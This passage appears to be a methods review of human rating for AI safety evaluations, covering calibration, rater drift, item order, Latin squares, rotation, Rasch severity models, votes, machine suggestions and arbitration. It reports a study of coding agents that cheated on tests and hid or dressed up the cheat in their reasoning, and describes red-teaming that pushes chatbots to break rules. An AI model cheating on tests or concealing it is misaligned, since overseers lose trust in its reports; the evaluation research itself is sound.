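The clearest evidence that detailed rules raise agreement comes from an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 posts as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that gave their own views and 0.78 in the group that followed detailed guidelines. It was 0.15 in the third group, which was asked the same question as the second but given only a short definition of hate speech. Telling raters to apply a standard did not raise agreement unless the standard was detailed. The groups differed in their written instructions, so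 the experiment does not show how much a calibration session adds.

Projects with repeated sessions have had mixed results. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten raters labelled three sets of 50 documents, with a discussion and a revised rubric after each. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 on the first set to 0.72 on the second and 0.88 on the third. The raters in *Recovering Patient Journeys* (2022), who marked medical terms in tweets, improved less steadily. At the end of training, their agreement on the exact type and boundaries of a term was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither project had an untrained comparison group, and some sets may have been easier than others.

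A short session can leave a lot of disagreement. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had 15 Korean speakers score answers from 31 language models to questions about Korean culture and society. Raters had a detailed rubric and a model answer for each question, attended a 30-minute training session with examples, and had to justify their scores. Two raters scored each answer from 1 to 5:

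| Difference between the two scores | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| One point | 30.7% |
| Two points or more | 17.1% |

The two raters' scores were within one point of each other for about 83% of answers, compared with 52% expected if both had picked scores at random. There were no untrained raters for comparison, so we can't tell how much the half-hour session helped. Son and colleagues found that large gaps often involved raters who gave several answers the same score very quickly, or who took more than 1,000 seconds over one answer. They suspect negligence or lost concentration, and better training in the rubric would not fix either. They excluded answers with large gaps from the final dataset, so it shows more agreement than the raters' original scores did.

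Longer preparation does not guarantee agreement either. The psychiatrists still disagreed after 90 minutes of practice, and so did the Setswana students after their training rounds. The benchmark developer held many sessions for his clinical experts but still described psychiatrists as struggling to agree.

### How raters change as they work

Raters may also change their standards without being told to. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at teenagers. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Five people labelled each dialogue, so the repeated sets covered 150 dialogues.

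On average, raters kept only 65% of their technique labels the second time. They were faster (5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6) and more certain of their answers. But they hardly agreed more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could easily be chance. A calibration leader therefore should not treat raters' growing confidence as a sign that they agree.

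The researchers held a calibration session after the first week but did not discuss any example dialogues, to avoid influencing particular judgements. The changes could have come from practice, the session or both. The session's small effect on agreement is at least consistent with the idea that raters need to argue over actual items.

Markiewicz and colleagues see signs of growing competence. The two expert groups listed more consequences and intentions in the second round, and a language model given 30 examples identified the techniques slightly better when the examples came from the later labels (0.536 versus 0.521). But the researchers measured that score against labels the same raters had produced in the two middle weeks, after the calibration session. The later labels might match the middle-week labels better partly because the raters had already changed their habits.

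Even when raters' labels improve over time, the change makes it harder to compare models. On the same 150 dialogues, raters marked the technique "labeling" 46% more often in the second round and "liking" 25% less often. If they had labelled one AI model's transcripts in the first week and another's in the fourth, they could have reported differences of that size between two identical models. Testers can guard against this by mixing both models' transcripts throughout the project, or by having raters relabel a sample of the early ones at the end.

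### Who decides what counts as harm

A calibration session teaches raters a definition of harm that somebody has already chosen, often without much discussion. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. They found three common ways of settling the definition:

- People who reused a dataset usually inherited its categories. Two interviewees took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a popular test set, and another relied on a classifier's definition of toxicity.
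- People who wrote new datasets usually chose categories from published lists. One team that studied stigmas kept only those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.
- People who collected real conversations sorted them into types of harm. One team fixed 22 categories in advance, while another grouped the conversations afterwards and ended up with six.

Interviewees rarely challenged an inherited definition, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. They struggled with answers in which a model refuses and then complies. Only eight of the 22 included any human evaluation, and most had no criteria for choosing raters. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said that judging instructions for poison gas takes a professional. Fifteen interviewees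 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so large laboratories may work differently.

Raters on such projects could be calibrated perfectly to a definition that nobody on the team had examined.

### Agreement by spreading the leader's view

The strongest reason to distrust a high kappa after calibration is that raters may have learned to predict the session leader's answer. The leader has often written the rubric and chosen the gold labels, and may also decide which raters keep their jobs. The hate-speech experiment shows how effective instruction can be, and the paper concludes that detailed guidelines lead raters to apply "a specified belief rather than their subjective view". If raters are predicting the leader's answer, their labels record the leader's standard, even when kappa is high.

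Raters can also converge on a standard that the leader does not share. Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained raters with two of the researchers, who separately labelled 50 examples for each of two tasks and then agreed on their answers. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judgement | Raters with each other | Raters with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: is the answer clear? | 0.91 | 0.54 |
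| Conversation: does the source support it? | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| News summary: is it clear? | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| News summary: does the source support it? | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Most of the disagreements involved vague text, where the raters were more lenient than the experts. The researchers did not want this leniency, but the raters still shared it after a pilot, feedback, rewritten instructions and rulings on difficult cases. Internal audits, in which a project lead on the raters' side checked samples of their work, gave average quality scores of 96% to 99%. These audits would not have revealed any leniency that the project lead shared.

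Such problems are easier to see when researchers keep every rater's original, independent label and calculate agreement from those labels. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a tool for detecting unsafe reasoning by AI models, three experts labelled 50 samples and discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. The paper then reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 on samples where each expert had initially chosen a different one of the three labels. No two initial votes match on such a sample, so kappa for those votes must be negative, and −0.5 if the three labels were equally common. The 0.74 must therefore describe labels from after the first vote, and probably reflects the discussion.

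The second practice is to measure agreement on production items, which raters label in the main work. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two raters both labelled 45 of the 194 responses in a calibration round and reached a kappa of 0.66 on whether a response was safe. The study's most sensitive claims rested on a second round of 256 responses, but it gives no separate agreement figure for that round. After training, the dark-web project assigned each document to a single rater, so nobody could tell whether the kappa of 0.88 lasted. A laboratory can check agreement during the main work by giving a random sample of production items to a second rater who does not see the first label.

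Agreement in production work after a calibration session can't show that the shared rule is right, because raters who absorbed the leader's view will apply it when they work alone. Testing the rule requires people who did not attend the sessions. The labels raters gave before the discussion can at least show how the group reached agreement. If 18 of 20 disputes ended with the leader's label, the others may have deferred to authority, or the leader may have been the only one who knew the subject. The reasons raters wrote down before the discussion would help to tell which.

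## Item order, session limits and rotation of raters

Even when raters apply the same rule, the items they have just read can influence their labels. A chatbot's vague tip about picking locks may look harmless right after a working recipe for explosives, but alarming after twenty polite refusals. This is a *contrast* effect, in which the label moves away from the previous item. In the opposite effect, *repetition*, the label moves towards the previous one.

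### How the previous item changes the next label

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both effects in existing crowd-work data. They predicted each label from the correct answer, as judged by experts, and the label the same worker had given the previous item. If workers responded only to the item in front of them, the previous label would not improve the prediction.

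Workers showed contrast in two tasks with two possible answers. They judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events came first in the second. Workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time were less likely to choose an answer right after choosing the same one than right after choosing the other one. The odds ratio was 0.84 in the first task and 0.57 in the second. At 0.57, an answer with a 50% chance of being chosen after the other answer has a 36% chance after the same answer.

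One possible cause is the gambler's fallacy, in which people who expect two answers to be about equally common feel that a run of one must end soon. The effect was not significant across all workers, probably because some gave every item in a batch the same label.

Workers who scored translations on a 100-point sliding scale tended to give each one a score close to the previous one. Translations that followed a low-scored one averaged 0.18 standard deviations below those that followed a high-scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all of them had read the translations in the same order. Some of that remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since each translation always had the same predecessor. The effect was strongest in the first third of a batch of 100 and weakest in the last third, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. Mathur and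 colleagues think that workers were still getting used to the scale.

In about 300,000 labels from almost 600 trained and audited judges at Bing, Thomas and colleagues found that judges tended to repeat the first label they gave in a session. When that label was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When it was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect".

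Some of this matching must come from severity, since a harsh judge tends to start with "bad" and keep giving it whatever order the items come in. But the second label matched the first more often than the third did, and matches kept declining until some time after the tenth label. This decline is better evidence of an order effect, because a judge's severity would not fade within ten labels.

Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a contrast effect in the same kind of work. Judges who began with twenty good documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than judges who began with twenty poor ones. None of these studies used transcripts of AI systems, so a laboratory can't predict from them which way earlier items will shift its own raters' scores.

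The order of questions about a single item also affects the answers. In a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, which *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) summarises, people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They called 46.6% of the tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. A laboratory that swaps two questions on its form between tests of an old model and a new one could therefore change the reported rate by several points.

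### A separate order for each rater

A rater's score for an item can be modeled as the item's merit, plus the effect of the items before it, plus random error. If all raters read the items in the same order, that effect is the same for every rater, and averaging their scores can't remove it. If each rater has a separate random order, the effects differ and tend to cancel out in the average.

Suppose that the previous item moves a score six points up or six points down, with equal probability. The typical error that remains in an item's average score is then:

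| Raters per item | One shared order | Separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.5 |

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater the items in a separate order, which costs nothing. But safety projects usually have two or three raters per item, and with so few, much of the error in a single item's score remains.

Giving each rater a separate order may also lower measured agreement. A shared order biases raters in the same direction on the same items, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If a laboratory switches to separate orders, kappa could fall even though the labels improve.

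Item order affects averages for whole models less than scores for single items. If a rater reads the transcripts of several models in random order, each model's transcripts come after good and bad ones about equally often. Mathur and colleagues therefore expect little effect on the ranking of systems, but warn against relying on individual scores for error analysis or for training automatic graders. They add that someone could cheat by always placing one system's output right after a bad one.

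With few raters, random orders can be uneven by accident, so that one model often comes first or often follows the worst one. A *balanced Latin square* prevents this. Each row is one rater's order, and each model appears once in every row and once in every position. In the balanced kind, every model also comes directly after every other model equally often. For four models:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
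|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Rater 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Rater 4 | D | A | C | B |

Model B follows A for rater 1, D for rater 3 and C for rater 4. Each of the other three models also follows every other model exactly once. Any bias that depends on which model came before therefore affects all the models alike. The number of raters should be a multiple of the number of rows, and an odd number of models requires two squares.

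### A complete protocol

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, combined most of these precautions. "Response drift" is their name for how far a model's answer departs from a reference answer written by experts, and has nothing to do with drift in raters. Their 47 volunteers each scored answers from ten models to the same 62 questions, from 1 (completely unfaithful to the reference) to 5 (completely faithful). That came to 620 answers per person and 29,140 scores in total. The procedure had four steps:

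1. Each rater put every question to every model and saved the answers without the models' names.
2. Each rater did five practice questions, discussed them in a group, and had to match the experts' scores at least 80% of the time.
3. Each rater scored the 620 answers in an order based on a balanced Latin square.
4. Raters were to do no more than 60 ratings in a session and to take breaks between sessions. Most needed several weeks, and about 60 hours of work.

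A Latin square could balance the order of the ten models more than four times over with 47 raters, but balancing the order of all 620 answers would take 620 raters.

Agreement was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. There was no comparison group without the precautions, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the agreement. Two of the models also scored far better than the other eight, which raises both statistics. The raters had collected the answers themselves and may have remembered which model wrote each one, which weakens the blinding.

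The parts of this protocol differ in how well other research supports them:

| Precaution | Basis |
|---|---|
| A separate order for each rater | Order effects measured in crowd workers and trained judges |
| Every rater scores every model | Arithmetic: a harsh rater lowers all the models' scores alike |
| Breaks between sessions | Experiment with TOEFL raters, where more frequent breaks went with better scoring |
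| No more than 60 ratings a session | Custom |
| An 80% pass mark | Custom |

Aledhari and colleagues don't test the limit of 60 or give a source for it. It may hardly have restricted anyone, since the raters reported working one to four hours a day and 60 ratings would take almost six hours, based on 60 hours for 620 answers, or nearly six minutes each. Collecting the answers probably took some of those 60 hours, which would make a full session shorter. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a cap on items per session "may be worthwhile", but don't name a number.

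A limit on the number of items can't be reused across projects, because items take such different times to rate. Sixty of the driving images would take a minute, while sixty of the agent transcripts in *Inter-Agent Influence*, at 10 to 40 minutes each, would take 10 to 40 hours. A laboratory should set the limit in working time and convert it to a number of items. For two-hour sessions, which the best TOEFL group had, and transcripts that take 20 minutes each, the limit is six transcripts.

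*SafeTutors* also uses the 80% pass mark, which suggests a convention. The mark is an even weaker test with five practice questions than with the 15 or 30 items in *SafeTutors*. If each question had one answer to score, someone who matches the experts only 60% of the time would have a 34% chance of getting the four matches needed to pass.

### Rest and relief from disturbing material

*Rotation* means moving raters between models, topics or tasks on a schedule. Laboratories do this because it might rest people who are tired of one kind of work, and because it limits how long anyone spends on disturbing material.

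The evidence that switching to a different kind of transcript rests raters is indirect, because the studies of long sessions support breaks, not changes of task. The closest evidence comes from Bing, where judges could move between thousands of labelling jobs and more than half worked on two or more within any twelve minutes. Judges who worked on more jobs in a day matched gold labels less often, by about 0.3% for each extra job. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that switching caused the errors, since careless judges may switch more and some judges may switch because they are doing badly. But the data give no sign that variety makes raters more accurate.

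The second reason is the raters' health. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that a red teamer may have to imagine being a trafficker or a racist harasser, plan what that person would ask, and then judge how useful the model's answer would be. They see a risk of *moral injury*, which is distress from acting against one's own moral code, even for a good purpose. They also compare red teamers to content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from social media and some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

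The essay does not report a study of its own, and Gillespie and colleagues write that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. They mention one study in which red teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological difficulties. Raters who only read transcripts don't have to play the attacker, so moral injury is probably less of a concern for them than repeated exposure. The two jobs can overlap, though, as they did for the crowd workers Ganguli and colleagues recruited.

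Gillespie and colleagues list several protective measures: warnings, breaks, the right to opt out, monitoring of raters' mood, and letting people choose topics they can tolerate. They don't discuss rotation. The case for it is an inference from the harm they attribute to prolonged exposure, and rotation spreads that exposure over more people without reducing the total. They also warn that monitoring mood can turn into workplace surveillance, and that workers who fear for their jobs may avoid the therapist on call. The organisers of one red-teaming event took the therapists not being used as a sign that the event had been safe, which Gillespie and colleagues think may be a mistake.

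Opt-outs can bias ratings of the worst material, because the raters who remain are not a random sample of the team and may judge it more mildly than those who left. This is not a good reason to refuse an opt-out, but it is a reason to measure raters' severity.

### What rotation does to comparisons

Suppose rater A flags 30% of a set of transcripts and rater B flags 20% of the same set. A laboratory then tests two models that behave identically and has each rater judge one of them.

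| Assignment | Model 1 | Model 2 | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads all of model 1, B reads all of model 2 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Each reads a random half of both | 25% | 25% | None |

Reading more transcripts makes the first design worse. With 500 transcripts per model, the 10-point gap is 3.7 times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would lead the laboratory to conclude that model 2 is safer. With 5,000 per model, the gap would be almost 12 times its standard error. The test accounts for chance in which transcripts the laboratory sampled, but not for who read them.

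Gaps of this size are realistic. Even after Thomas and colleagues adjusted for session length, the middle half of Bing's judges spanned 13 points on the 100-point scale, far more than the usual difference between two versions of the search engine. Rotating raters over time is just as risky as rotating them between models. If rater A reads the old model in March and rater B reads the new one in June, the change of rater looks like a change in the model.

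The second design solves the problem without statistical adjustment, because a rater's severity affects both models alike. It is a less time-consuming version of the protocol in which all 47 people scored every model. One of the 47 agreed least with the reference answers in 68.4% of model-question combinations, but excluding that person did not change the main findings. At 20 minutes per transcript, reading 620 of them would take each rater over 200 hours, so most laboratories would have to give each rater a random share.

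Scores can shift with the date of labelling as well as with the rater. In April 2021, one of Bing's search metrics, which normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day, fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The team traced the fall to judges in a few countries and suspects that a religious festival had changed their routines. New labels brought the score back to normal. Thomas and colleagues recommend sending out the items from all systems at the same time and repeating some items in later batches to detect changes in how the judges label.

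### Estimating severity with a Rasch model

Raters can't always share the work evenly, because only some of them read Arabic or know chemistry, some have opted out of a topic, and some leave halfway through. The laboratory can then have everyone label a common set of items, estimate each rater's severity from it, and adjust their other ratings to account for it.

Exam boards have long used the *many-facet Rasch model* for this purpose, and Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to labels of hate speech. For a rater choosing between neighbouring scores k − 1 and k on one question about one item:

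log(P_k ÷ P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score k, and the logarithm is natural. θ is how hateful the item is. δ is how extreme the question is, which matters because far fewer comments call for genocide than show disrespect. α is specific to the rater, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k.

Sachdeva and Boudol call α severity, but higher scores on their scale mean more hate, so a rater with a high α tends to give lower hate scores. Most people would call that rater lenient. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same form for the quality of summaries, where higher scores are better, so a high value there means a strict rater. Comparing severities requires checking which way each scale runs.

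With a single yes/no question, δ and τ are the same for every transcript and can be absorbed into θ:

log(P(flag) ÷ P(no flag)) = θ − α

Now let A and B label the same 100 transcripts:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A passes | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Under the model, the odds that A flags a transcript, divided by the odds that B does, are e^(α_B − α_A). This ratio doesn't depend on θ, so it is the same for every transcript, however harmful. It also equals the number of transcripts that only A flags divided by the number that only B flags, which here is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. The difference between the two raters, α_B − α_A, is therefore log 3, or about 1.10. The 80 transcripts on which they agree don't affect this result.

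The table fits a simple mixture of 60 plainly harmless transcripts that neither rater ever flags and 40 doubtful ones, each of which A has a 75% chance of flagging and B a 50% chance.

Suppose that A then reads model 1 alone and flags 30% of its transcripts, while B reads model 2 alone and flags 26%. Model 2 looks safer. But if both models' transcripts fall into the same two groups, 40% of model 1's are doubtful and 52% of model 2's are. A would have flagged 39% of model 2's transcripts, so it is model 2 that gives more cause for concern. (Rasch software estimates a separate θ for each item instead of assuming two groups.)

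The estimate from 100 shared transcripts is rough because it is based on only 20 disagreements. The 95% interval for the ratio of 3 runs from about 1.1 to 8. With 400 shared transcripts in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.8 to 5. If violations are rare, raters will agree on most shared transcripts, so the shared set should include many doubtful cases. A laboratory that can mix the models across raters from the start should do that instead of relying on the correction.

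Without shared items, you can't tell a worse model from a harsher rater, however much data you have. If rater A has read only transcripts from model 1 and rater B only transcripts from model 2, adding 1 to θ for every model 1 transcript and 1 to A's α leaves the predictions unchanged. The corpus that Sachdeva and Boudol use has 50,070 comments and 11,143 human raters, and its original scale was built on 70 comments, each labelled by more than 200 people.

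The model also assumes that a rater has one fixed α. A rater who drifts may have a different value in June than in March, and one who is strict about weapons but relaxed about insults needs a value for each. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as a finding about the raters or the questions, and investigate them. The hate-speech corpus, for example, went from five possible answers to two on its question about genocide after its makers found that the steps between the answers did not work properly for human raters.

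Putting A and B on one scale doesn't show which of them is right. If B passes recipes because B knows enough chemistry to see that they wouldn't work, converting B's labels to A's standard makes them less accurate. Gold items labeled by a chemist would show whether this is happening.

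## Second ratings, majority votes and adjudication

*Cross-review* means that a second rater labels an item that another rater has already labelled. Suppose rater A flags a transcript because the agent seems to have faked a test result. The laboratory can then do four things:

| Procedure | Effect on the label | Can agreement still be measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second rating: B reads the transcript without A's label | None until a rule combines the two labels | Yes |
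| Sighted review: B sees A's label and confirms or changes it | B's answer replaces A's but leans towards it | No, because B's label depends on A's |
| Majority vote: B and C both read it blind | The label that two of three chose stands | Yes, if the laboratory keeps every vote |
| Adjudication: B reads it blind, and a discussion or a third person settles any dispute | The ruling replaces disputed labels, and undisputed ones stay | Yes, from the labels given before the ruling |

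Sighted review, in which the second rater sees the first rater's judgment, can save time. If the first rater cites the line in the log that proves something was faked, the second can check it in a minute instead of reading for half an hour. But the second rater will probably not look for what the first missed.

Laboratories often have a second person read only the flagged items, as CAISI did when people confirmed the cheating its software had found. In the earlier example of 2,000 conversations, the raters flagged 80 of the 100 real violations and 95 harmless conversations. If equally accurate raters check these 175 conversations independently, they flag 64 of the real violations and about five of the harmless conversations again. The share of flags that are correct rises from 46% to 93%, but missed violations also rise from 20 to 36.

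The laboratory can't calculate kappa from this design because nobody reread the other 1,825 conversations. The check isn't blind either, even with A's label hidden, since raters who receive only flagged conversations know what A thought. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged conversations solves both problems.

### What votes buy

Let each rater mislabel a share *e* of items, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when at least two raters are wrong:

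error of a majority of three = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

At an error rate of 20%, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%. The same reasoning for five raters, at least three of whom must be wrong, gives the last column:

| Error of each rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Liao and colleagues use this calculation to decide how many answers to buy for each driving image. They prove that going from one odd number of votes to the next reduces the error only if each rater is wrong less than half the time. If most raters would fall for a trick in a transcript, more votes make the wrong label more likely.

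Calling the third rater only when the first two disagree gives exactly the same labels as always using three. At 20% error, two raters disagree on 32% of yes/no items, so this takes 2.32 ratings per item instead of three. If the third rater is an expert who is wrong only 5% of the time, the final error is 5.6%, slightly better than a majority of five for less than half the ratings. Most of that error comes from the 4% of items on which both original raters made the same mistake, so nobody called the expert. Laboratories can also cancel ratings that are likely to end up in the minority. Liao and colleagues' policy for this dropped about 35% of repeat ratings while preserving over 99.9% of the majority labels.

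A majority vote is a poor way to find subtle violations. If each rater notices a violation 40% of the time, a majority of three catches it 35% of the time, while at least one of the three flags it 78% of the time. At a specificity of 0.95, treating any flag as a violation would produce too many false alarms, on about 14% of harmless items, compared with 0.7% for a majority vote. A laboratory looking for rare failures could send every item with at least one flag to an adjudicator, who can dismiss the false alarms.

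### When raters share their mistakes

All these figures depend on independent errors. In each row below, every rater is wrong on 20% of items on average:

| Source of the errors | Two raters agree | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 68% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| A rubric gap that misleads everyone on 10% of items, plus slips | 82% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
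| A shared suggestion that is wrong on 20% of items | 88% | 19.0% | 19.4% |

With the rubric gap, no number of votes can bring the error below 10%. In the last row, all the raters see the same machine suggestion, accept it unchecked four times out of five, and otherwise judge for themselves with an error rate of 20%. Voting then barely helps, and five votes are slightly worse than three. Agreement rises as voting becomes less useful, so a laboratory that judged its labels by agreement would prefer the worst row.

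Shared fatigue works like the rubric gap. If all the raters are too tired to notice subtle violations, a majority of them will miss the same ones, and adjudication won't help because they never disagree. Raters who work at different hours or attended different calibration sessions are less likely to make the same mistake.

### Suggestions on the screen

Machine suggestions are the best-studied source of shared errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in English-to-German translations and then score the translations from 0 to 100. Some translators started from unmarked text, and others started with error marks from a system based on GPT-4, which they could edit.

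| Correlation between two raters | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that raters gave directly | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Scores calculated from the marked errors | 0.327 | 0.671 |

Zouhar and colleagues attribute the rise in the second row to the pre-filled marks. They consider the first row more meaningful because only people gave those scores, though the marks had drawn all the raters' attention to the same places.

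The researchers argue that the translators did not accept the suggestions blindly. The translators edited as much at the end of the task as at the beginning. When the researchers inserted errors that the system had not marked, such as nonsense about squirrels, assisted translators marked them in 71% of cases and unassisted ones in 56%. Assisted scores also matched separate expert judgements more closely, which suggests that some of the added agreement was real improvement.

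Other results indicate that the suggestions may have influenced the translators. Translators marked 0.45 errors per passage without suggestions and 1.63 with them, close to the system's 1.51, and their average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7. With suggestions, they scored the damaged text below the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% without. The method also ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, and Zouhar and colleagues warn of a bias towards systems that share a model with the error marker. A safety laboratory would face the same risk if one of its models suggested the labels for another.

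Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a language model's suggestions affect a majority vote. Their 410 crowd workers labelled themes in quotes from community conversations on topics such as vaccines. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. Some workers saw themes suggested by the model. They were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and took the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these labels as the reference for measuring the models' accuracy, the models scored significantly higher.

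The workers who saw suggestions passed the comprehension checks about as often as the others, so such checks would not have revealed the suggestions' influence. A laboratory that validates its automatic grader against labels from people who saw the grader's verdict will probably overestimate the grader's accuracy in the same way.

Whether reviewers correct a suggestion also depends on how much work a correction takes. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that was right "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Half the participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure. The other half also had to type the right one, and they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

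Requiring people to type did not reduce overall accuracy, which was 68% with typing and 66% without, a difference that disappeared in the regression analysis. People who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, which offset the errors they let through. That balance would differ where violations are rare and missing one is much worse than a false alarm. Raters who must write a paragraph to flag a transcript but only click to pass it have the same reason to let violations through, so the form should require equal effort for both.

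Participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that were simple typing errors, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for emissions reporting to recognise. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, and a bonus for the best performers made no difference. Beck and colleagues warn that studies which judge pre-filled labels by agreement between raters may overestimate the labels' quality.

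### Automatic graders as second raters

If human raters don't see a grader's labels, those labels can't influence their own. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, collected 491 runs in which a coding agent had cheated on its tests. Three language models judged whether the agent's written reasoning admitted the cheat, hid it or presented it as legitimate. One person labelled a random 150 of the runs without seeing the models' labels.

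| Rater | Called deceptive | Agreement with the person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.1% | 93.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.8% | 89.3% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 87.3% | 0.70 |
| The person | 24.0% | | |

(The models' shares in the first column come from all 491 runs and the person's from the 150.)

GPT-5.5 and the person disagreed on 19 runs. The published figures imply that in nearly all of them the model called the reasoning deceptive and the person did not, so they differed mainly in severity. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether the graders were too suspicious or the person was too lenient. Hu and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.8 their default judge because it agreed best with the person, which is reasonable only if the person was right.

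Each pair of models gave the same label on 93% to 97% of runs. A majority vote of the three would therefore be worth much less than three independent votes, and adding the person as a fourth voter would rarely change the result.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found an even wider gap between people and models on a harder task. Two human raters, a non-expert and a professional team, and five models labelled 90 items from the abstracts of astronomy papers as "answered", "not addressed" and so on. Kappa was 0.17 between the human raters and ranged from 0.20 to 0.71 between pairs of models. Every pair of models agreed more than any model did with a human rater. When people agree this little, their labels are a weak standard for judging any grader.

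A grader can still reduce how much people need to reread. In the reward-hacking study, a second person could have read only the 19 runs on which GPT-5.5 and the first person disagreed, instead of all 150. That check would miss every run that both had misread, so a laboratory should add a random sample of the runs on which they agreed.

### Matched raters and arbitrators in STAR

An arbitrator can weigh the reasons behind the losing label, which a vote discards. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming project at Google DeepMind that combined arbitration with careful matching of raters to attacks. In January 2024, red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. Each red teamer received generated instructions on which rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech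 and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

The project then assigned raters by the subject of the attack:

- Medical professionals rated conversations about medical rules.
- Fact-checkers rated conversations about public discourse.
- For attacks on a demographic group, the project aimed to use raters from that group, on the view that personal experience is a form of expertise.

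Two raters judged each conversation on a four-step scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely not", and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person, matched in the same way, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. The project kept all three ratings.

This trigger missed cases in which one rater chose "probably broke the rule" and the other chose "probably not". The two raters had reached opposite verdicts, but their ratings were only one step apart, so no arbitrator saw those cases. Laboratories that publish a yes/no rate should also send such pairs to arbitration.

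Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For other raters, the paper's text gives 30% but its results table gives 39%. The table's figure is more plausible because the table also shows 41% for these raters on each rule, so the gap is probably around five points rather than fifteen. The gap was significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

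Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters more often passed the chatbot because it gave a disclaimer, but they also more often objected when it failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. These results show that the choice of raters changes the measured rate. They don't show which group was more accurate, and the groups seem to have rated partly different conversations. Red teamers who targeted their own group did not succeed at a significantly different rate from others.

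Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the four-step scale and 0.47 for yes/no verdicts. That is no better than in the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, and well below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. Weidinger and colleagues calculated alpha "across all annotators", which leaves it unclear whether they included the arbitrators. The arbitrators should be excluded because they had read the other raters' reasons.

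The arbitrators' explanations were the most useful product of the procedure. Most arbitrators agreed in part with each rater and identified the words in the rules that had caused the disagreement. Raters had split over whether a story about discrimination "promotes" a stereotype, and whether bull riding is a "dangerous" activity. Weidinger and colleagues did not compare the arbitrated labels with majority votes or gold labels, so the project provides no evidence that arbitration made the labels more accurate.

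### Dividing a fixed budget

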